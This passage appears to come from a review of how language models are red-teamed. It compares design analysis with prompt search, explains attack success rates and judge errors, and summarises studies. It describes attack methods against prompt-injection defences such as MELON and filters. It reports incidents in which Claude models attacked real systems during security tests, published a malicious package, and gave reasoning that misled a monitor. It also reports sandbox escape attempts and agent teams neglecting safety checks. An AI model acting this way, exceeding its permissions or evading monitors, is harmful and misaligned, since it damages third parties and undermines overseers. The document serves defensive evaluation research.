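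The formulas for finding a failure still work when a model's outputs vary at random. The failure rate θᵢ is then an average over both the inputs in a class and the possible replies to each input. But Böhme and Paul's assumption that one test shows whether a class fails no longer holds. If the model fails 20% of the time on each prompt in a category, a tester who tries one prompt and moves on will miss the weakness four times out of five. It takes 11 tests to have a better than 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

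*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) runs 90 prompts repeatedly to collect 9,000 replies per model. Multiplying the average failure rate by the number of queries a service expects gives the expected number of failures, which can differ tenfold between models with similar benchmark scores. This estimate predicts failures in real use only if the 90 prompts resemble what users send.

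Knowing what users send is hard even for ordinary software. Chen and colleagues note that new products have no usage records, people use the same product differently, and habits change. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and 10% resemble the second, the model will be right about 87% of the time, compared with about 59% if those proportions are reversed.

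That evaluation came from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which had no real usage data and built its mixes of tasks from benchmarks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, estimating a failure rate for each class and treating the mix of classes as uncertain.

Frankl and colleagues also assume that testers notice every failure. Hamlet and Taylor thought large-scale random testing was impractical without an automatic way to judge the results. Language models can now judge them, but they make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when real failures are rare. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of good replies. In the example with 100 categories, random testing would produce about five false alarms for every real failure. Testing the correct shortlist would produce about one false alarm for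 every two real failures, so an imperfect judge strengthens the case for analysis.

Adversaries choose their inputs, so a weakness that causes failures in 0.001% of ordinary uses can cause them in most of an attacker's attempts once the attacker knows how to trigger it. Repairing rare weaknesses may therefore be worthwhile, although it is wasted effort in the debugger's nightmare. But about 91 of the 101 weaknesses in that example remain after debug testing, and an attacker may need only one. If the developer repairs that one, the attacker can switch to another, which breaks the basic assumption that testers can sample at random from a fixed distribution. A tester can still ask how often an attacker with a given level of access and number of attempts would succeed, but the answer is not the failure rate in ordinary use.

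Finally, Frankl and colleagues assume that each repair removes one weakness and introduces no new failures, which they recognise is a simplification even for ordinary programs. The assumption is much less realistic for a model, because further training changes weights that also affect its other answers. This can help, as when Jagadeesh and colleagues' training on health conversations improved results on unrelated evaluations. But a repair that prevents one failure in 100,000 uses and causes the model to refuse one harmless request in 1,000 makes the system fail more often.

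Retesting after such a repair must therefore include ordinary requests. Repairs outside the model, such as removing a permission, are usually easier to check because they don't change the model's weights.

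## What each method has found in AI systems

No published trial appears to have given two teams the same AI system and budget, with one team working from the design and the other searching for prompts. The 2023 comparison with forum jailbreaks came close, but nobody recorded the effort spent on either side. The remaining evidence comes from software security, from experiments that varied one part of a search, and from testers who used both methods together.

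### The nearest comparisons

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four techniques to OpenMRS, a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In systematic testing, people wrote and ran test cases based on a standard list of security requirements. In exploratory testing, they made up tests as they went, using their own knowledge and the results of earlier tests. The other two techniques were automated. One used tools that attacked the running program without access to its source code, and the other used tools that scanned the source code for patterns that suggest a vulnerability.

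The code scanners found the most vulnerabilities, but exploratory testing found more severe ones, and each technique found some that the other three missed. The manual techniques found about as many vulnerabilities per hour as the automated tools, or more. In two earlier studies by Austin and colleagues, on systems of under 500,000 lines of code, the automated tools were faster, so the ranking may depend on the system and the tools.

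Experience with the system may matter too. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) describes a course in which students found a median of 2.47 vulnerabilities per hour by exploratory testing and fewer with the other techniques. But exploratory testing was their last assignment, and they had learned a good deal by then.

These techniques match the two methods only loosely. Systematic testing resembles design analysis because its tests come from what a system should guarantee, although the list of requirements was general. The tools that attack a running program resemble prompt search. Exploratory testing mixes the two, and scanning source code has no real equivalent for a model's weights. Different techniques found different vulnerabilities, which is the result most likely to apply to AI. The amount of work involved may be why nobody has run such a trial on an AI system.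 Collecting the data took four graduate students a combined 11 months of full-time work and 20 months of part-time work, in addition to the students' assignments.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the closest controlled experiment on AI in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They changed only the attacker's instructions, keeping the attacking model and the search algorithm the same. They rewrote five real sets of red-teaming instructions to name a harm at three levels of detail, such as physical harm, loss of life, and loss of life from a particular poison. They then ran 22,500 attacks on five open models.

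More detailed instructions did not reliably raise the success rate, which was 18.3% for the broadest instructions, 16.1% for the middle level and 17.3% for the most specific. Against one well-guarded model, GLM-5.2, naming a specific physical harm cut the success rate from 13.9% to 5.3%, probably because the model was especially likely to refuse such requests. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best.

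This is not evidence against design analysis, because the instructions named a harm without giving any reason to expect a failure there. But it does show that a fair trial would have to control the instructions, because a difference between two teams' results could otherwise come from their instructions instead of their methods. The choice of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as the choice of model to attack, at 1.31. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) fixes the number of queries, but uses this to compare the components of an automated search.

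### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft's red team has used both methods, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe what it learned from more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. They recommend starting from the harm a product could do, given its abilities and where people use it, and working backwards to how someone could cause it. A creative-writing assistant and a tool that summarises patient records might use the same model, but a mistake in a patient summary could be far more dangerous.

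Working backwards also rules out some tests, such as trying Base64 on a small model that cannot read it. This reasoning is design analysis, even if the tester then searches for prompts.

The team found that simple techniques often worked as well as methods that calculate a prompt from a model's gradients, and sometimes better. Gradient methods require computing power and access to the model's internals. They also attack only the model, though attacking the system around it may be easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded a machine-learning detector for phishing. The attackers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

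In one operation, the team first used prompts in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The team wrote the prompts by hand, but they also had to understand how the system's parts fit together. A search aimed only at making the model say something harmful would not have been guided toward these steps.

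Sometimes the weakness was outside the model, most clearly in the video service that used an outdated copy of FFmpeg. Safety training would not have fixed this problem. The service's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research showing that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the tokens. The fix was to transmit the data more safely.

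The team could answer other questions only by running the model. To look for gender bias in an image generator, they wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. An analyst studying a plan of the system might suspect bias in the training data, but could not tell how often the bias would appear. The team also played users in distress in long conversations with a chatbot, and worked with specialists in psychology and medicine to decide which replies were risky.

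This evidence comes from practitioners' experience rather than an experiment. The paper presents five cases chosen to illustrate its lessons, and does not report how many failures each technique found or how many hours each took. No second team tested the same products in a different way. The claim that simple techniques often work as well as gradient methods is therefore an informed judgement from people who have seen many systems at one company. As the number of products grew, fully manual testing became impractical, so the team supplemented handwritten prompts with PyRIT, a tool it built to generate prompts, run attacks and score replies.

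### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed set of known attacks or a generic search with little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

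The table gives some of their results for prompt injection. The fixed attack is a standard template from a public benchmark, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
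| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are separate models that screen for injections.

The GPT-5 Mini columns show that a low score on fixed prompts can mislead, because an attacker can use other prompts. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even with no defence. A developer who added PromptGuard and measured 0% might have credited the filter, but the search succeeded 75% of the time with or without it.

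The problem is worse when developers train a defence on examples similar to the test. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection. The success rate was 32% when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their email contest, and 96% under the adaptive search. The scenarios differed, so the rates do not measure the effect of adaptation exactly, but they fit the same explanation.

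The re-test used knowledge of each defence's design to guide an extensive prompt search, so its headline figures cannot be credited to either method alone. For each defence, the researchers chose an attack they thought was likely to work. For the attacks that used reinforcement learning, they gave the attacking model the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and wrote scoring rules to suit that defence. The attacker then had 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample, and learned from the results.

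One of the defences, MELON, allows a rough separation of the two by running the model twice. In the first run, the model carries out the user's request and MELON records its tool calls. In the second, MELON replaces the request with an instruction to summarise the material the tools returned. If the model repeats one of its earlier tool calls, the instruction for that call probably came from the material, and MELON flags an injection.

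MELON works only if an injected instruction has the same effect in both runs. An attacker who wasn't told how MELON worked still succeeded by search 76% of the time on the model Llama 3.3 70B, because some attacks happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker was given the full design, it soon tried instructions that told the model to behave differently when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%. Knowing the design cut the attacker's failure rate by about four fifths, but search alone had already produced most of the success. This is also a single defence tested on one model, and Nasr and colleagues did not report a test in which an attacker knows the design but gets only a few attempts.

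Design analysis gave a clearer answer than prompt search for some defences. In "plan-then-execute" systems, the model decides which steps to take before it reads any untrusted material, so a planted instruction cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out because their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios, a guarantee that no number of failed attempts could have established. The design also limits what an assistant can do, since one that has to read an email before deciding what to do cannot plan every step in advance.

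The study also compared people with the automated search in 29 scenarios that both attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favored people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario while the search had one run at each. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Automated search has improved since then, as GPT-Red's results showed. Both approaches were forms of prompt search, so the comparison does not show whether it is better to start from the design.

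### When a test environment is not isolated

Some failures depend more on the setup around the model than on the wording of a prompt. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

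In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, an open online library that supplies most software written in Python. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

Before attacking a test copy of the email assistant, an analyst would check that the test environment was isolated. In these incidents that assumption was false, and one attempt to reach an outside address would probably have revealed the open connection. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

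The open connection does not explain why the models kept attacking. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. For the later assessment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in a way that favoured continuing its task.

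The company's tests before release had missed this because none combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was simulated or real. A search through thousands of prompts would also have missed it unless someone had set up that combination.

Once Anthropic knew which conditions to look for, it built new tests around them. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Another test gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of their restricted environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape in 70% of those runs, although it took severely harmful actions in only 27% of runs of the security exercise. These rates may be higher than in normal use because the program running the tests actively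 tried to draw out bad behaviour. Also, a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct this time.

The investigation uncovered another false assumption, that a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to what is happening. One of Anthropic's monitors was designed around this assumption. It reads a model's actions and reasoning after the event. Mythos 5's reasoning described everything as simulated, so the monitor would have flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

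Neither method found these incidents in advance. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of past tests, and the fourth in records that this search had missed. Better isolation would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

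### When safe agents form a team

A system can also fail because of how it divides work between copies of a model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model. In one task, the agents and teams had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500.

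Nobody could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. The average cost would then be at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had a manager, who divided the job into eight parts, and eight programmers, who had no direct contact with one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

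The pattern reversed on a different task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Even a thorough evaluation of a single agent would not have predicted how a team would behave, nor would a test of the same team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, notice harmful results or try to fix them. On the sepsis task, controlling for these three behaviours reduced the average gap from 24 points to 4.

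This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the results, because something else could have affected both. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to the result of each run, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The changes that worked fit the explanation. The most reliable was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped. All the models were versions of Claude, so other companies' models may behave differently.

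A design analyst reading a plan of the team could have found the missing role by asking who was responsible for testing the finished program. But only an experiment could show how much that role mattered.

### Sorting attacks by the defence they test

In an ordinary prompt search, a successful attack does not show which safeguard failed. In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) tried to solve this by designing each attack to test a particular safeguard. They treat a chatbot's defences as four checkpoints. One looks for harmful words in the request, another judges the request's purpose, and the other two examine the wording and purpose of the reply.

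They chose 81 harmful requests and rewrote them using 13 techniques, each aimed at one checkpoint. The techniques included replacing letters with symbols, presenting a request as research, asking for the answer in an abstract format, and asking how to detect a crime instead of how to commit it. A judge model rated each reply from 0 (a refusal) to 3 (a full answer). The table shows the average rating as a percentage of the maximum.

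| Checkpoint the attack was aimed at | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the reply | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the reply | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Dhahbi and Thimmaraju conclude that the checks on replies are the weakest. Their experiment cannot establish this, because the attacks aimed at replies also made the request sound legitimate. An attack succeeds only if both the request and the reply get past their checks, so a technique that makes both more likely will do well even if the checks on replies are no weaker than the others.

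The four checkpoints may not exist as separate parts. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju call them an abstraction, since safety training affects a model's whole behaviour, and they could not see the companies' actual filters. Techniques aimed at the same checkpoint also varied in success, which suggests that the checkpoints do not determine the result. Against Claude, the three techniques aimed at the wording of the reply scored 24%, 54% and 74%.

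The scores may also be too high, because the judge saw the general category of harm instead of the original request. It may have given a high rating to a sensible answer about how to detect identity theft, which would be of little use to a thief.

The study is more convincing as evidence against the theory that the models rely on spotting harmful words. If they did, disguising those words should have raised the scores. But replacing letters with symbols and splitting a request into pieces both scored lower than the plain request on all three models. Claude sometimes pointed out that the user had split up the request, and then refused. For GPT-5 the differences were less than one percentage point, but they still don't support the theory.

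Checkpoints are most useful to someone who can see inside the system. The developer of the email assistant could record what the filter received, whether it blocked the message, what the model wrote and which tools it tried to use. The developer could then trace where a successful attack got past each safeguard.

### Using one method's findings in the other

A successful prompt is useful to a design analyst when it suggests a cause of the failure. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, many of the injections that got past the filters looked like routine administrative notes. A filter that receives only the note has no way to check whether it relates to the user's request. For the email assistant, this suggests that a similar note in a calendar invitation or an attachment would also get through, and that the filter might work better if it also received the user's request. Both predictions are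 easy to test. Rahn and colleagues' categories of request are already close to hypotheses of this kind.

Findings from design analysis can give a prompt search a precise goal. For example, if an analyst discovers that an email assistant's approval screen shows only the model's description of a draft, a program can search for emails that make the model leave a recipient out of that description. An automatic check can then compare the description with the actual draft.

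| | Design analysis | Prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Tends to find | Faults in permissions, connections, test environments and the division of work | Wordings that get past a particular model or filter, including ones that nobody predicted |
| Tends to miss | Behaviour that a model learned in training and no document describes, and assumptions that nobody thought to question | Faults outside the model, harms that are not among the search's goals, and situations that the test never creates |
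| What it can establish | That a certain kind of attack cannot work, if the design really rules it out | That an attack does work, and how often it works under the conditions of the test |
| How a finding becomes a hypothesis for the other method | A doubtful assumption gives the search a goal and a place to put its inputs. MELON's reliance on comparing two runs suggested looking for instructions that act in only one of them. | A feature shared by successful prompts suggests a cause, which predicts failures elsewhere. Injections that pass as routine notes suggest that the filter lacks context. |

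## What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met. Nasr and colleagues broke defences for which near-zero rates had first been reported. Those early rates depended on the attacks used as much as on the defences. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They draw their answer from statistics and from the social sciences, where researchers often have to measure things they cannot observe directly.

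### The quantity behind the rate

A clinical trial uses survival among its own patients to estimate survival among future patients. A red team's success rate is likewise an estimate of how often attacks of some kind would succeed, including on requests the team did not try. Chouldechova and colleagues call this underlying quantity the attack success probability, α. Four choices determine it:

- the population of harmful requests from which the testers draw their sample
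- the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and the system's settings
- the definition of success
- the rule for combining several attempts at the same request

If an attacker gets K replies to each request and needs only one of them to succeed, then

α = P(max s(Rₖ, q) = 1, for k from 1 to K),

where q is a request drawn at random from the population and Rₖ is the system's kth reply to it. The function s equals 1 if a reply truly meets the definition of success and 0 if it doesn't, so the maximum is 1 when at least one reply succeeds.

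The combining rule can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tester tries two versions of an attack on five requests. Version A works on the first three requests, and version B works on the third and fourth. The tester could report 50% (the average over all ten attempts), 60% (the better version), 80% (requests on which either version worked) or 20% (requests on which both did). Chouldechova and colleagues found that one jailbreak paper used the name "Top-1" for counting requests on which any version worked, while another used it for the success rate of the best version. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers two families of attack and three models, counting a success by any version gave rates 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the best single version.

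Chouldechova and colleagues consider a comparison meaningful if it meets two conditions. The underlying quantities must be comparable, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled. Confidence intervals would not help, because they describe only sampling error.

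### One reply against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the first condition to a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which introduced a method called generation exploitation. The method leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues compared it with GCG, which calculates a string of tokens from the model's weights. On Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for generation exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that their method was more effective.

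The generation exploitation test collected eight replies to each request under each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and a judge decided whether it succeeded. The GCG test ran 500 steps of the search on each request and then took a single reply.

If each reply to a request has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is

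1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

A request that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 would therefore almost always count as a success for one method and a failure for the other.

This doesn't show that GCG is the better method, because a one-reply rate doesn't determine the 392-reply rate. If each reply had a 31% chance of success on every request, practically every request would succeed within 392 replies. If 31% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the rate would stay at 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, taking 392 of the 500 strings that GCG produces along the way and counting a success if any works. Even then, the two methods would use different amounts of computation, since each GCG step requires a lot of it.

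The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. If every attempt had a 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. As in the Best-of-N experiments, some targets were probably much harder than others.

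Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much the settings had contributed. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of Huang and colleagues' settings and under two more settings with a higher temperature. A higher temperature makes a model pick less likely words more often. On the 13B model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily with temperature.

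A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose that at a low temperature, two out of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20% whether each request gets one reply or 49. If each request instead has a 20% chance per reply at a high temperature, the one-reply rate is still 20%, but with 49 replies each, all ten requests will almost certainly succeed at least once. The real change was less extreme. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from combining more varied replies with many attempts. On the smaller 7B model, the one-reply rate also rose with temperature, so the settings had some effect even without repeated attempts.

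### Asking again without a jailbreak

If many attempts alone can produce a high success rate, a jailbreak should outperform the plain request repeated equally often. Studies don't always check this. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was one reply to each plain request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31%, and the best jailbreak reached 88%.

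Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to that model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one successful reply. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%. The researchers call the comparison with 88% inexact because they used a different judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most replies. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which is very high and tends to make a model's text erratic, so the judge may have wrongly counted some nonsense as successes.

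Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. They sent Llama 2 7B a different set of 50 harmful requests. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 100% when judged by a program that looks for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model with written criteria. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. Repetition alone therefore seems to get real harmful answers from this model, but the measured rate depends heavily on the judge.

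Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports the best of K attempts also show that the method beats taking the best of K replies to the plain request. Best-of-N would be a harder baseline to beat.

The number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two on the model Vicuna. One repeatedly rewords the request, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in layers of fiction. When rewording had five separate searches and DeepInception had a single reply, they succeeded on 64% and 32% of requests. With one search for rewording and five replies for DeepInception, the rates were 16% and 66%. The experiment cannot show which attack is better, because the researchers changed both attacks at once and a single search also explores fewer wordings. A graph of each attack's success rate against the number of attempts would be more informative than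 either pair of figures.

### Requests that are not harmful

Even when two rates estimate comparable quantities, the requests may not represent the harm the testers want to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, based on AI companies' usage policies. Their one-reply baseline ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. These high rates could mean that the models were very unsafe, or that many of the requests were harmless.

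Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. In the adult content category, one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. A model could answer both without violating the policies under any reasonable reading.

Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political category, despite OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. Chouldechova and colleagues looked most closely at this category. They compared its ten requests with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time, and judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, might break it for seven and would not break it for two. Many of the requests asked whether the model could produce campaign material, without naming a candidate or a group of voters. A model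 that said yes and asked for details had not yet produced anything forbidden.

Others might sort the seven borderline requests differently, but a model could still score 90% in this category without a single clear violation. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the only request that clearly called for refusal. The resampling result comes from the same 160 requests, so its 83% must also include some answers to harmless questions, as must the 88% for the best jailbreak.

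Poorly matched requests also undermine comparisons between categories. A higher success rate for adult content than for crime may only mean that the adult content requests were milder.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge's verdict is only a substitute for the true answer to whether a reply was a success. The judge's true-positive rate, TPR, is the chance that it flags a reply that really is a success. Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the chance that it flags a reply that isn't. Suppose the system gives one reply to each request. A share α of the replies are real successes, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining share, 1 − α, are not successes, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives

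expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how one judge can make two equally safe systems look different.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, α | 50% | 50% |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is right equally often on both systems, but it misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

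α = (expected rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction gives 50% for both systems. To estimate the judge's error rates, someone has to label a sample of each system's replies by hand, and also a sample for each kind of attack if the judge's errors vary between attacks. Without the correction, a system with a true success rate of 1% would appear to have a rate of about 31% if the judge made errors at the same rates as it does on system B.

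Real judges treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's way of responding safely as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

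The choice of judge can change the ranking of attacks just as much. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little online text, the attack's success rate was 96% when measured by searching for refusal phrases, the highest of eight attacks, but 2.7% when measured by the language-model judge, the lowest. The higher figure is clearly misleading, since 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies that the researchers checked only translated the request back into English. In other cases, two judges can disagree because they define success differently.

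More attempts give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless replies 39.5% of the time. Biroli found a similar error rate in a real judge. On the 20 requests that were hardest to break, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies, and almost every success it reported was false. At that rate, sampling 100 replies per request would make about three quarters of those requests look broken.

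*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four widely used judges with human labels. On sets containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. This understates their general accuracy, because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the easy refusals. But flagged replies are the ones that matter in a best-of-many search, where a single one counts as a success. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. Combining several judges did not reliably solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

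Testers can also ask the same judge several times. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a success only if all ten of a judge's verdicts agreed. This gave success rates 12 to 24 points lower than a single verdict did, though the attacks stayed in the same order. Removing the randomness from the judge's answers eliminated the difference. Repeating the question therefore guards against random errors, but not against a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

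### Testing a claim from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 calls it "our most robust model to date" on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark consists of 1,804 prompt injections in 37 scenarios, based on attacks from public contests. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%.

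The two models' rates are reasonably comparable because both models faced the same attacks with the same numbers of attempts. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had targeted, because attacks tailored to those models would have put them at a disadvantage. The comparison with other companies' models is less certain. The best of those models had a rate of 9.2% with 15 attempts, but Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested them through public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

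The rate for Fable 5.1 also includes runs handled by the older Claude Opus 4.8. A filter passes requests to Opus 4.8 when it detects that they might involve cyberattacks or biology, which happened in 23% of runs. Passing them on seems to have made little difference to the rate, since one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 handled and four succeeded in the other 5,471.

The 0.1% rate therefore comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. Judge error is probably less of a problem here than in tests of harmful text, because it is easier to check whether an agent leaked or deleted data. But with so few successes, one false positive per thousand runs would more than double the rate.

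The claim applies only to this benchmark, and a second test in the same document gives a different ranking. Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. Gray Swan then made 200 attempts on each scenario against the newer models. The table shows results without Anthropic's extra detectors for injected instructions.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios with any success |
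|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the trained attacker. Fifteen attempts with the benchmark's fixed coding attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time, and a single attempt by the trained attacker succeeded far more often, so the larger number of attempts cannot explain Fable 5.1's worse result. The two tests used different attacks and scenarios, so they estimate different quantities.

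Anthropic warns that fixed benchmarks can give a false sense of security, but also describes the second test as deliberately generous to the attacker. The attacking program had practised on the same scenarios, and a real attacker who tried 200 times would risk detection. Because the program trained against earlier Claude models, its methods may happen to work better on some newer models than on others. With the extra detectors on, it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 2.05% of attempts and in 18 scenarios. The evidence supports the claim that Fable 5.1 resists this collection of known attacks better than Opus 5 does, but not the broader claim that it is harder to attack by prompt injection.

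Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their conditions to red-teaming that only aims to show that a failure can happen. Showing this requires one confirmed example, not a rate. If one of the trained attacker's injections did make Fable 5.1 carry out a harmful action, Anthropic can look for the weakness behind it without knowing how often the attack would work.

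## Judging how severe a failure is

The severity of a weakness is how much harm it can cause in use, given who can reach it and what it exposes. One confirmed injection shows that an attack can work, but not how severe the weakness is. People who call a failure severe may mean any of six things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
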